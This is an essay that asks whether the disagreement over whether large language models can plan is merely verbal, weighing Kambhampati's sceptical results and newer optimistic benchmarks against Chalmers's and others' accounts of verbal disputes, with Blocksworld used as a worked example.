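# Is the Dispute over Whether Language Models Can Plan Merely Verbal?

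## The competing claims about planning in language models

In artificial intelligence research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers have worked on it since the field began, and have built specialised programs that do it quickly and reliably. A large language model instead learns from a very large body of writing and produces text a small piece at a time. In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his research group began testing whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve standard planning problems. He wrote in a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM that the results were "quite contrary to the anecdotal claims" then in circulation. Researchers have continued to disagree, and their published claims appear to contradict each other.

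Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning". Their evidence came from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, working without outside help. The May 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), concludes that the newest models "might finally be able to plan". They tested systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write out long working before they answer, without tools.

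The third claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, plans lines of rhyming verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, made this claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They reported that the model often represents a candidate rhyme word internally before it begins a line, and that this representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme.

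### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software outside the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. To get from the text to the probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, in each layer and at each position in the text. Users never see these activations, but researchers can record them, and can also change them to see how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did both in their study of rhyme.

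The opening of an answer matters a good deal because the model cannot take back a token once it is written. If a correct answer has to start with a step that is not obvious, the model must give that step a high probability before any of the later steps exist. It might do so because a very similar problem appeared in its training data and it reproduces the pattern. Or it might use information already in its hidden activations about where the answer is heading. This second possibility is called latent planning, which means planning in the hidden activations without a written plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply the term only where an internal representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it.

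Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer. This is text, sometimes pages long, in which they try out steps, write that something has gone wrong and start again. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, began this line of models. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train such models. The model receives a problem, writes intermediate text and finishes with a marked answer, which a separate program checks. Training then adjusts the model so that texts ending in correct answers become more likely.

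The reward in this procedure usually depends only on the answer, so a model can be rewarded even when its intermediate steps make no sense. This is one reason Kambhampati's group objects to the word "reasoning" and prefers "intermediate tokens". The usual name is convenient, but using it does not settle whether the text records any reasoning.

### A planning task with three blocks

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which tests o1, sets out the precise technical sense of "planning" used in this literature. A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions with conditions and effects, and a goal. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, each of whose conditions are met when it is taken. The task involves no chance, and its description includes everything relevant.

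The field's standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block A is on block B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. A plan that works is to take A off B, put A down, pick up B and put B on C. The table below checks this plan against the rules that Kambhampati (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, gave in plain English for a talk.

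| Step | What the rules require first | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A on B; B and C on the table; hand empty |
| Take A off B | A is on B; nothing is on A; the hand is empty | Hand holds A; B and C on the table |
| Put A down | The hand holds A | A, B and C on the table; hand empty |
| Pick up B | B is on the table; nothing is on B; the hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
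| Put B on C | The hand holds B; nothing is on C | B on C; A and C on the table; hand empty |

Every requirement holds in the state one row up, and the final state has B on C, so the plan is valid. This check needs no judgement, and a program can do it for plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues used one such program, VAL, to check every plan their models produced, including some with several hundred steps.

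The shorter plan "pick up B, put B on C" fails at the first step because A is sitting on B, even though the plan mentions exactly the blocks in the goal. Omitting only "put A down" from the full plan also makes it fail, since the hand is still full when it has to pick up B. Adding two steps at the end, picking up A and putting it on B, would make the plan longer than necessary, but it would still be valid because B would still be on C. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan and leave aside the harder problem of finding a shortest one.

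Finding a plan takes more work than checking one. A classical planner, the traditional program for this task, works by searching. From the starting state in the example, the only permitted actions are taking A off B and picking up C. The planner works out the state each action leads to, then the actions permitted from those states, and continues until it reaches a state with B on C. This search is trivial because three blocks and one hand allow only 22 states, but five blocks allow 866, and the number soon becomes far too large to go through one by one. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first.

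People who build classical planners value soundness and completeness. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues agree with the sceptics that language models have neither guarantee.

Changing the names in a problem also doesn't change how a classical planner searches for a solution. In the same talk Kambhampati presented a version of Blocksworld in which picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", taking it off another block "feast" and putting it on another block "overcome". A block that is on another block "craves" it. The goal is now that B craves C, and the plan is to feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, and overcome B from C. The problem's structure is the same, but a person or a language model can no longer draw on knowledge of how blocks behave. Renamed tasks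 of this kind, which papers call "obfuscated" or "mystery" tasks, have become the sceptics' main way to distinguish planning from the recall of familiar material.

### Which system is supposed to plan?

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model can solve the three-block task has to decide what to test, and that choice affects the conclusion more than it appears to.

In the simplest setup, the model answers directly, so its first tokens are the first step of the plan. If those tokens are "pick up B", the answer is wrong regardless of what follows. If the model works out the consequences of its steps, it must do so in its hidden activations, helped only by the steps it has already written.

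A model with a reasoning trace can revise its plan before answering. It can write "pick up B", then write that A is in the way, and give a different first step in its final answer, which is the only part the checker sees. It can also write down the state after each step, much as the table above does, so it doesn't have to carry everything in its activations. But models may not actually use the trace this way. Kambhampati's group trained small models on traces from the wrong problems and found that their answers stayed about as accurate, which counts against reading the trace as a record of the steps that led to the answer.

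The remaining arrangement combines the model with external checkers. In the LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model suggests a plan and the checkers test it. If the model suggests "pick up B, put B on C", a checker can report that the first step is impossible because B has a block on it. The model then tries again, and the loop continues until a plan passes. The combined system returns only plans that pass, so it is sound if its checkers are sound. It is complete only if the model eventually suggests a plan that works. Valmeekam and colleagues attached a checker to o1 in the same way, which shows that a model that produces a reasoning trace can also be used with an external checker.

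In a different design, the language model translates the problem into formal notation and passes it to a classical planner. The user still types a request and receives a valid plan, but the classical planner does all the searching. It would be natural to say that the assistant as a whole plans, but odd to say that its language model does.

A "model with tools" can mean a model that can keep notes or one whose answers are checked externally, and only the external check brings a guarantee of correctness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first kind. It compared models' performance on questions about planning tasks when they answered directly, when they used a reasoning trace, and when they worked inside an agent program that let them read and write files. In the files, the models kept lists of states still to explore, states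 already visited, dead ends and candidate answers, but they got no feedback on whether an answer was right. For seven of the eight models on which the agent program worked, overall accuracy was no better than with a trace alone.

### What "LLMs can't plan" denies

In a 2024 paper, Kambhampati's group denied that language models can plan "by themselves", a phrase meant to exclude outside checkers. The same paper recommends combining a model with a checker and credits the combined system with sound plans. A reliable planning assistant built this way is therefore consistent with the group's claim.

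Reasoning traces are a harder case. The group had already tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user instructs an ordinary model to write out its steps, and had found that it helped little. Its denial therefore covered some written working, but not models that learn in training to write long traces, which were not yet available to test. When o1 was released, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, still denied that the older models could plan, but called the new ones "large reasoning models". They found that o1 did much better than earlier models on small block problems but was not robust on larger or renamed ones, and they stressed that its answers were not guaranteed to be correct.

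In this vocabulary, o1 is not an LLM. Corrêa and colleagues use the term more broadly and count GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as LLMs, although the sceptics would class both as reasoning models. Much of the clash between "LLMs can't plan" and "LLMs might finally be able to plan" comes from this difference in labelling. The two groups had similar findings on older models. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. Corrêa and colleagues' results largely confirm the earlier conclusion for the models it was about, although they present the results as overturning it.

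Specifying the system does not resolve the dispute over the rhyming claim so easily. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplets directly, without a reasoning trace or tools, and Kambhampati's group denies that models plan under those conditions. The difference is in the task. A couplet has no list of permitted actions, and no program can certify its second line as valid, as VAL can for a plan to move blocks. A reader could accept everything that Lindsey and colleagues observed and still refuse to call it planning, while another could find that refusal unreasonable because many people use the word to mean choosing where to end up and then working towards it.

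Distinguishing the systems does not resolve the dispute over the newest models either. Corrêa and colleagues think the question "can LLMs plan?" is being settled in the models' favour. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Zhu, November 2026) is much less favourable. Zhu used a language model to invent more confusing names for the parts of planning tasks, and found that these names could cut performance by more than 70%. Strong reasoning models were among the systems affected.

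Kambhampati himself has suggested that the dispute is partly verbal. In his 2023 essay he denied only that language models plan "as it is normally understood", and in his 2024 talk he attributed the divide in the literature to "misunderstandings about what planning involves". If he is right, some of the disagreement should disappear once everyone uses "planning" in the same way. But his group also maintains that the older models retrieve something close to a remembered plan rather than search for a new one, and that claim is true or false whatever anybody means by "planning".

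## What makes a dispute merely verbal

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the philosopher William James described a dispute that ends as soon as people explain what they mean by a phrase. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that this depends on what they mean by "going round". The man passes from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, then to its north again, so in one sense he does. But he is never behind the squirrel or beside it, because it always keeps its front towards him, so in another sense he doesn't. The people arguing already agreed about how the man and the squirrel had moved, so once the two senses were separated, James wrote, there was "no occasion for any farther dispute".

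David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) builds a general account around this example. It starts from the idea that a dispute is verbal when two people agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. This idea is harder to make precise than it seems.

### Kinds of verbal dispute

On one natural definition, a dispute is merely verbal when the two sides use the same sentence to make different claims. The sentence expresses one claim, p, for the person who asserts it and another, q, for the person who denies it, and both accept that p is true and q is false. Chalmers calls such disputes narrowly verbal.

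This definition misses many cases, because people usually intend their words to mean whatever other speakers mean by them. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) repeats an example from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson 2014). Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German, replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German *Billion* does. Guido intends to speak ordinary English, so he really does contradict Fozzy, and he is wrong. Yet they would have nothing to argue about if they wrote the number in digits.

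Chalmers therefore prefers a broader definition. A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some word in it, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. This covers both Guido's mistake and the squirrel dispute. "In virtue of" has to mean more than "because of". If an argument about a word made two people enemies, and they then contradicted each other out of spite, the argument would have caused their later disputes, but those disputes would not be verbal. As a rough check, Chalmers suggests asking whether reasonable parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word.

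A dispute is partly verbal when it arises partly from a disagreement about a word and partly from a disagreement about the facts. Two people at James's tree, for example, might disagree both about what "going round" means and about whether the man completed the circle. Chalmers points out that agreement can also be verbal. Two researchers may both say that a model plans but mean such different things by "plans" that they agree on very little.

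Some disputes about words are worth having. Whether an act counts as murder or torture, for example, can determine what happens to the person who did it. Chalmers reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing the parties care about depends on the word.

Other philosophers use that phrase for simple misunderstandings, as when one person means a river bank and the other a financial bank. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, separates these from disputes in which both sides know they use a word differently. New York's tax authority classes burritos as sandwiches, and two people who know everything about burritos can still argue about whether it should. So showing that sceptics and optimists about language models understand each other would do little to show that their dispute is not merely verbal, because people can have a wholly verbal dispute while knowing that they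 use a word differently.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. If two people agree about every movement at the tree, their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is verbal. Two others might dispute the same sentence because they agree that the man goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse. Their dispute is about which animal is there. Chalmers makes the same point about free will. He thinks some pairs of philosophers disagree about moral responsibility and others disagree only about what "free will" means.

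A dispute over whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes could be merely verbal if the critic accepts everything Lindsey and colleagues reported and refuses only to call it planning, but not if the critic doubts that the internal representations have the reported effects. So nobody can settle in general whether the dispute over "language models can plan" is verbal, only whether a particular sceptic and a particular optimist are disagreeing about words.

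### Banning the word

Asking people to define their terms is an unreliable way to detect a verbal dispute, since many words have no clear definition and people are often wrong about how they use them. Chalmers's alternative, the method of elimination, does without definitions:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with any forms and synonyms that both sides accept as equivalent.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
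3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a factual dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception for very basic words.

Step 2 requires the new disagreement to be "part of" the old one, which excludes irrelevant disagreements. Under Chalmers's working test, the new disagreement qualifies if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead the parties to agree that the original is true, and agreeing that the new sentence is false would lead them to agree that the original is false.

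In 1995 a jury acquitted the American football star O. J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife and her friend, but people went on arguing about whether he was a murderer. Chalmers uses this as an example of a dispute that survives a ban on the disputed word. Without the word "murderer", people can still disagree about whether Simpson attacked his ex-wife with a knife, and a definition can't settle that. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet is different. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union changed its definition so that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not. Without the word "planet", two people who know Pluto's size, shape and orbit would struggle to find anything about Pluto to disagree over.

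People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet might also disagree about whether science should respect tradition, and settling the second disagreement could settle the first. Chalmers excludes such cases because the disagreement about tradition affects the verdict on Pluto only through the word "planet". He reads the Pluto dispute as an argument over what that word ought to mean. In his slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he says that people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree about Pluto, whereas people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

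For language models, the ban would cover "planning", "plan" and "planner". It would also cover "valid plan", but that term can be replaced by its definition, which does not use the word. Many sentences would remain available, such as "before the model writes its first move, it has worked out where several possible first moves would lead". If a sceptic and an optimist disagree about that sentence, and their verdicts on planning depend on it, their dispute is at least partly about the model. If they seem to disagree only because "worked out" is as unclear as "planning", they can ban that phrase too and try again.

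When a dispute is about what something is, Chalmers recommends a variant called the subscript gambit. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom-1 and the second freedom-2. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, which is a better question than the one they began with. But if they agree about everything both kinds of freedom involve, they were arguing only about the word "freedom".

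We can do the same with two simplified notions of planning. Planning-1 is producing valid plans by any means, and planning-2 is producing them by search, that is, by working out where different actions would lead and choosing among them. A sceptic and an optimist can then ask whether a given model does planning-1, whether it does planning-2, and whether a system that does only planning-1 will break down on unfamiliar tasks. If they agree on all such questions, it is hard to say what else about the model they could disagree about.

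One of the disputants may still protest that only planning-2 is *really* planning. Chalmers expects this reaction. The protest might be a claim about how most people use the word, which linguists could investigate. If it is meant as more than that, he thinks it concerns nothing that anyone interested in the subject itself should care about. Someone who already knows that the man goes round the squirrel in one of James's senses but not in the other learns nothing more about the man or the squirrel by hearing which sense is *really* "going round".

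### Where the method can mislead

The exception in step 3 concerns what Chalmers calls exhausted vocabulary. If a language had only one descriptive word, "tall", banning it would leave people unable to state even a real disagreement about height. English is much richer, but he thinks a few of its words are nearly as hard to replace. Two people might agree on all the physical and behavioural facts about a mouse and still disagree about whether it is conscious. They could not state their disagreement without "conscious", "experience" and related words, yet the dispute doesn't look verbal. Chalmers calls this reaching bedrock, and he says the same of the moral "ought".

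Cohnitz thinks this exception is too lenient on philosophers, because they mostly argue about basic terms. He takes up Chalmers's example of Martians who look at two apples on a table and count three objects: each apple, and the two together. If the Martians and human beings have different basic notions of existence, they may have no neutral way to state the difference. The method would treat their dispute as real. Cohnitz says they are talking past each other but cannot resolve the dispute by drawing distinctions, and he calls this a deep conceptual disagreement.

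"Planning" is probably not a bedrock concept, because people can say a good deal about states, actions, searches and internal representations without using the word, as in the first section's explanation of how a classical planner works. A sceptic could still reach bedrock by insisting that only a conscious being can plan. The dispute would then depend on the word "conscious", and the method might go no further. But a sceptic who argues from test results doesn't need to make that claim.

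Chalmers also warns that the method is a heuristic. It can't define a verbal dispute, because step 2 already asks for a disagreement that is not verbal. Nor can anyone apply it mechanically. Someone using it may even find a factual disagreement that played no part in starting the dispute. Chalmers describes the general form of such a case, but an example about planning is easier to follow.

Suppose Jo and Mo agree that a model can produce valid plans for new tasks and that it does so without searching. Jo calls this planning and Mo does not, so their dispute is wholly verbal. They also disagree about whether the test tasks were in the model's training data. Jo thinks they were not, and this is why he believes the model can handle new tasks. Mo thinks they were, but believes on other grounds that the model can handle new tasks. If Mo learned that the test tasks were new, he would conclude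 that the model must be searching.

If Jo and Mo agreed about the training data, they would now agree about the word too. If the tasks were new, both would say that the model plans. If they were old, Jo would lose his confidence in the model, and both would say that it does not. The question about the training data therefore passes the test for being part of the dispute, although Jo and Mo disagreed only over a word. Chalmers expects such cases to be uncommon and is not much troubled by them, since the method has still helped the parties find a question worth asking. They matter more to anyone measuring how much of an existing dispute is verbal. That person has to find a question on which sceptics and optimists differ, and also show that the difference helps explain why they say opposite things about planning.

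### Imagined communities and common usage

On a rival test, a dispute is verbal if each side would be speaking the truth in a community that talked as it does, whatever the individual speakers mean. Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, gives the example of an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If everyone in a community talked as she does but was otherwise like us, an outsider trying to understand them would conclude that their word "cup" covers any vessel made for drinking, and that what they say about glasses is true. People in a community that talked as Hirsch does would also be speaking the truth, so the dispute is verbal. The only remaining question is which community speaks plain English, and Hirsch thinks his does.

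Very few disputes pass this test. Hirsch describes a friend who claims that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community that said so would be ignorant of physics, and its members would take it back after a few experiments. Hirsch counts what people would say in the face of new evidence as part of how they talk, so any interpretation of their words has to respect it.

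To apply this to planning, we can imagine a community of sceptics who all say that a certain model does not plan. If they would withdraw the statement after seeing the model solve a large set of renamed tasks, they are making a prediction about the model, and an interpreter cannot make them right by adjusting the meaning of "plan". But if they would keep saying it whatever the model did and however it did it, the interpreter has good reason to think they mean something else by the word.

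Chalmers finds Hirsch's test helpful where people defer to common usage, but he thinks it misses other cases. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person says she lied because he wrongly supposes that any false statement is a lie, though he would correct himself if he thought about it. Another person denies that she lied. Chalmers considers their dispute verbal, since they agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how far she was to blame. But the first person's mistake has nothing to do with his community, so he would still be wrong in an imaginary community of his own, and Hirsch's test misses the dispute.

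Disputes between people who defer to experts about a word's meaning are hard to classify. Two people might both intend to use "planet" exactly as the astronomers do, but disagree about what the astronomers decided. Kocurek says their dispute about Pluto can be treated as verbal, because they end up giving the word different meanings, or as factual, because they follow the same policy for using the word and one of them has the facts wrong. He sees no need to choose. Chalmers's definition makes the dispute verbal, and that answer suits the question about language models better, since a mistake about what astronomers voted for is not a mistake about Pluto.

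Kambhampati invited this kind of question in 2023 when he denied that language models plan "as it is normally understood". If he and his opponents all mean to follow normal usage, some of them are wrong about it. A study of how people use the word "plan" might show who, though we would learn nothing about the models from it. There may also be no single normal usage. Specialists in automated planning may use the word differently from people planning a holiday, and each side of the dispute may be deferring to a different group.

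### Objections to verbal diagnoses

Chalmers's definition works best if people have beliefs, perhaps unspoken ones, about what their words mean. Cohnitz objects that young children use words competently before they have any concept of meaning, and so before they could have such beliefs. Chalmers can fall back on his rough check, which requires only considering what the parties would say if they agreed about the word. The objection also hardly applies to researchers who define their terms in their papers.

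His other objection is more troublesome. If the community fixes what Guido's words mean, it may also fix what his beliefs are about, and then it is hard to say what mistaken belief he holds about "billion". Cohnitz proposes looking instead at how people are disposed to apply a word across possible cases. Two people use "planning" differently if, given full descriptions of the same imaginary systems, they would apply the word to different ones even after careful thought. In practice, a sceptic and an optimist could therefore compare their criteria without either of them defining the word.

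Several philosophers think that merely verbal disputes have more to do with conversation than with the meanings of words. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as merely verbal only if the parties are sincere, do not disagree over the subject matter, and appear to disagree only because they use some piece of language differently. The sincerity condition rules out actors and people playing devil's advocate.

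Vermeulen (2018) proposes that a dispute is verbal if what the speakers are trying to get across is compatible, but each takes the other to be denying their own message. She claims that this requires less theory than the alternatives. Sassarini (2025) disagrees in an Oxford thesis, *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, arguing that if the community helps to fix what people's words and beliefs are about, it also helps to fix what they intend to say, and the old difficulty returns.

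Balcerak Jackson holds that the parties to a merely verbal dispute are answering different questions without realising it. Kocurek worries that it's hard to say what counts as a single question. "Is Pluto a planet?" looks like a single question, and both sides answer it. But Balcerak Jackson also concludes that both questions may be good ones, and this holds whichever account of merely verbal disputes is right. Even if every dispute about planning turned out to be merely verbal, it could still be difficult and important to find out whether models search, or whether they prepare for words they have not yet written.

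Sassarini's own objection goes further. It holds that a fisherman and a biologist who agree about the anatomy of whales but disagree about whether whales are fish may disagree about what it is to be a fish. Most philosophers say they disagree about the word. On Sassarini's view, settling the disagreement would take theoretical work in biology, such as deciding whether ancestry matters more than the ability to interbreed, and a dictionary would not help. A sceptic might similarly say that researchers are trying to find out what planning is and that some proposed criteria are mistaken.

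A defender of the verbal diagnosis can best reply by following Chalmers, who recommends asking what role a concept is supposed to play and then finding out what plays it. Perhaps search explains why some systems cope with unfamiliar tasks and others fail, while the mere production of valid plans does not. That would be a discovery, and people could disagree about it in advance. They could also state their disagreement without the word "planning", so the method of elimination would reveal it. Sassarini's argument is a good reason not to stop at the observation that two people define a word differently. It gives less support to someone who insists on a disagreement about the nature of planning but cannot connect it to anything else.

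Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, observes that anyone who calls a dispute merely verbal accuses careful people of arguing about nothing, and so bears a heavy burden of proof. Kocurek argues that no diagnostic test works for every dispute, and that there may sometimes be no fact about whether a dispute is verbal. One reason is that the same statements can fit more than one account of what a speaker believes and means. This is less of a problem in the dispute over planning, where the parties have published their tests and reasons, than in metaphysics, where nobody can run an experiment.

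### The argument in three premises

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the dispute over planning in language models is merely verbal. Kambhampati comes closest with his remark about "misunderstandings", but his group also makes claims about how the models work that go well beyond the word. The thesis is still worth stating in its strongest form. Take a particular sceptic and a particular optimist who disagree about whether a particular model plans:

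1. The parties apply different criteria for "planning".
2. They agree on what the model has been observed to do.
3. No further factual disagreement explains their opposed verdicts.

Therefore their dispute is merely verbal.

The second premise is about results, such as how many of the model's answers a checker accepted, or what happened to its output when researchers altered its hidden activations. It only needs to cover results that bear on one of the two criteria, since a disagreement about the cost of running the model wouldn't weaken the argument. The third premise is about what the results leave open, including how the model arrived at its answers and how it would do on untried tasks.

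If the first premise is false, the argument fails. When people apply the same criterion and reach opposite conclusions, either they disagree about the facts or one of them has reasoned badly.

A test from Kocurek's *Modeling Metadisputes* makes the effect of the other premises easier to see. Roughly, a dispute is wholly verbal if it would disappear whichever side adopted the other's interpretation of the words, wholly factual if it would persist under both interpretations, and partly verbal otherwise. In every row of the table below, the optimist means planning-1 (producing valid plans) and says that the model plans, while the sceptic means planning-2 (producing them by search) and says that it doesn't. Only their beliefs about the model vary between rows.

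| What they believe about the model | If both meant planning-1 | If both meant planning-2 | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think its plans are valid and that it does not search | Both say it plans | Both say it does not | Wholly verbal |
| Both think it does not search, but only the optimist thinks its plans are valid | They disagree | Both say it does not | Partly verbal |
| Both think its plans are valid, but only the optimist thinks it searches | Both say it plans | They disagree | Partly verbal |
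| Only the optimist thinks its plans are valid, and only the optimist thinks it searches | They disagree | They disagree | Wholly factual |

All three premises are true in the top row. In the next row the second premise is false, because the parties disagree about something a checker could establish. If the checker rejected the model's plans, the optimist would give in and the dispute would end. If it accepted them, the sceptic would still refuse to call the model a planner, and the remaining dispute would be wholly verbal.

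Where the parties disagree only about search, the third premise is false, and the kind of dispute that remains again depends on the evidence. The sceptic would accept that the model plans if it were proven to search, and neither side would have to change how they use the word. But if it were proven not to search, the optimist would still say that it plans, since planning-1 never required search.

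In the bottom row, the different criteria do not contribute to the disagreement, since the parties would disagree whichever criterion they shared. Under Chalmers's wording, this dispute might still count as partly verbal because the two people mean different things, but pointing this out would not end the argument.

Even when all three premises are true, they show only that a dispute is wholly verbal. It is *merely* verbal if, in addition, nothing the parties care about depends on the word. That may be false if they are really arguing about how people ought to use "planning", as the astronomers were about "planet".

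## The different criteria for planning

If the dispute over planning is merely verbal, sceptics and optimists must apply different criteria for "planning". Their short definitions suggest that they don't. In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, the slides for a 2024 tutorial, Kambhampati describes planning as coming up with a course of action that achieves given objectives, and Corrêa and colleagues define it in much the same way. Neither definition includes memory, search or guarantees. The researchers differ in how they design their tests and in which successes they refuse to count.

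### Six criteria in use

The simplest criterion is whether a system produces valid plans. Both groups score this the same way. Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid.

A model could produce one valid plan by luck, so a second criterion is reliability across different kinds of task. Corrêa and colleagues used eight domains, including block stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They also generated new tasks to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on reliability over time. It reports that AI agents built on language models reason well over a few steps but often fail to behave coherently over many.

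Success on renamed tasks is a third criterion, and the two sides describe it in almost the same words. Corrêa and colleagues say renaming tests "pure symbolic planning", and Zhu says it tests a model's "pure planning ability". To check that people can pass such a test, Kambhampati's group gave five paid volunteers one renamed block task each, with a bonus for success. All five found a valid plan, as Kambhampati reported in his April 2024 talk.

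In his own writing, Kambhampati also requires that the system work the plan out instead of retrieving it, and that it can guarantee the plan is correct without an outside checker. Other researchers differ on what outside help a model may have. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, allowed no code or other tools when they tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. The title of *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) implies a more permissive criterion, under which a model that needs instructions can still count as planning.

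The sixth criterion, used by researchers who study hidden activations, is that a representation of a later outcome shapes the steps before it. The result doesn't have to be good. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, planned towards a wrong answer. The same model wrote an acceptable poem without planning. A system can therefore meet the first criterion and fail the sixth, or the reverse.

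### Kambhampati's retrieval argument

Kambhampati says that language models perform "approximate retrieval". A database returns the records that exactly match a query, and a search engine returns similar records without altering them. A language model produces a likely continuation of the prompt, which may match nothing in its training data. Kambhampati objects that the models mix and match familiar material without establishing that the result works. He isn't accusing them of copying, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati 2024) says they have almost as much trouble memorising things exactly as people do.

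One of Kambhampati's arguments is that a language model takes the same time over each token however hard the question is. He and his colleagues imagine asking one whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, a question on which any general procedure may run for ever. The model would reply as promptly as usual, so they argue that it can't have worked the answer out. This is convincing for problems of unlimited size, but less so for a three-block problem, whose 22 possible states a fixed amount of computation might well cover. A model that writes a reasoning trace can also use more tokens on a harder problem.

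He also argues that correct answers are weak evidence, because the web contains many conclusions that people have already drawn. Interviewers used to learn something about a candidate's reasoning by asking why manhole covers are round, but now they mostly learn whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

A model might also succeed by learning a pattern. Kambhampati imagines training a program on a vast number of random logic puzzles that ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of constraints. He thinks the program would be more likely to learn that puzzles with many constraints per variable usually have no solution than to learn a procedure for solving them, so it would often answer correctly without solving the puzzle.

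This is why he is unimpressed by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. His group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 block problems with their plans, and it then solved 122 of 600 test problems. He allows that more training might raise the score, but says this would still only turn planning into retrieval. In his talk he mockingly proposed having a classical planner solve a trillion block problems, fine-tuning GPT-4 on the solutions, and writing a paper if it guesses right, even though the classical planner would have done all the planning.

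The joke works because a trillion solutions would cover nearly all block problems. Fine-tuning doesn't always depend on such coverage, since a model might learn a general method from a modest number of worked examples, as students do. Kambhampati sees no reason to believe that training a model on some consequences of a set of rules helps it compute the rest, but this is a prediction about unfamiliar tasks and could turn out to be false.

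Retrieval alone can't disqualify a system either. Researchers in automated planning have long built "case-based" planners, which retrieve an old plan and modify it to suit a new problem. Kambhampati himself compares language models to these planners, but he finds the modification missing. He divides planning into knowing the relevant actions, recipes and past cases, and assembling them into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. A model that answers the three-block task with "pick up B, put B on C" has some of this knowledge, since it picks up a block before stacking it, but it fails at the assembly.

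### Who gets the credit for a checked plan

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people questioning him. Kambhampati sees the same danger when a user keeps telling a model that its plan is wrong until it produces a correct one. The user knows the answer and may be steering the model towards it without meaning to. He writes that the "credit and blame" for the result belong to the user.

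He applies similar reasoning to software. If someone says that the correct plan is among a model's guesses, he asks who will pick it out. His example is the 24 puzzle, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Tree of Thoughts is a prompting method that its inventors presented as a kind of systematic search. His group came within 4% of its score by simply drawing 150 varied answers from the model and using an outside program to recognise a correct one. He concludes that the model was guessing and the program was ensuring that the result was correct.

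Kambhampati is right that the guarantee of correctness comes from the checker, but how often the combined system succeeds also depends on the model. When his group gave a model up to 15 rounds of feedback from the checker VAL, it solved 82% of ordinary block tasks but only about 10% of renamed ones. VAL works equally well on both, so the difference came from the model's guesses, as he and his colleagues acknowledge.

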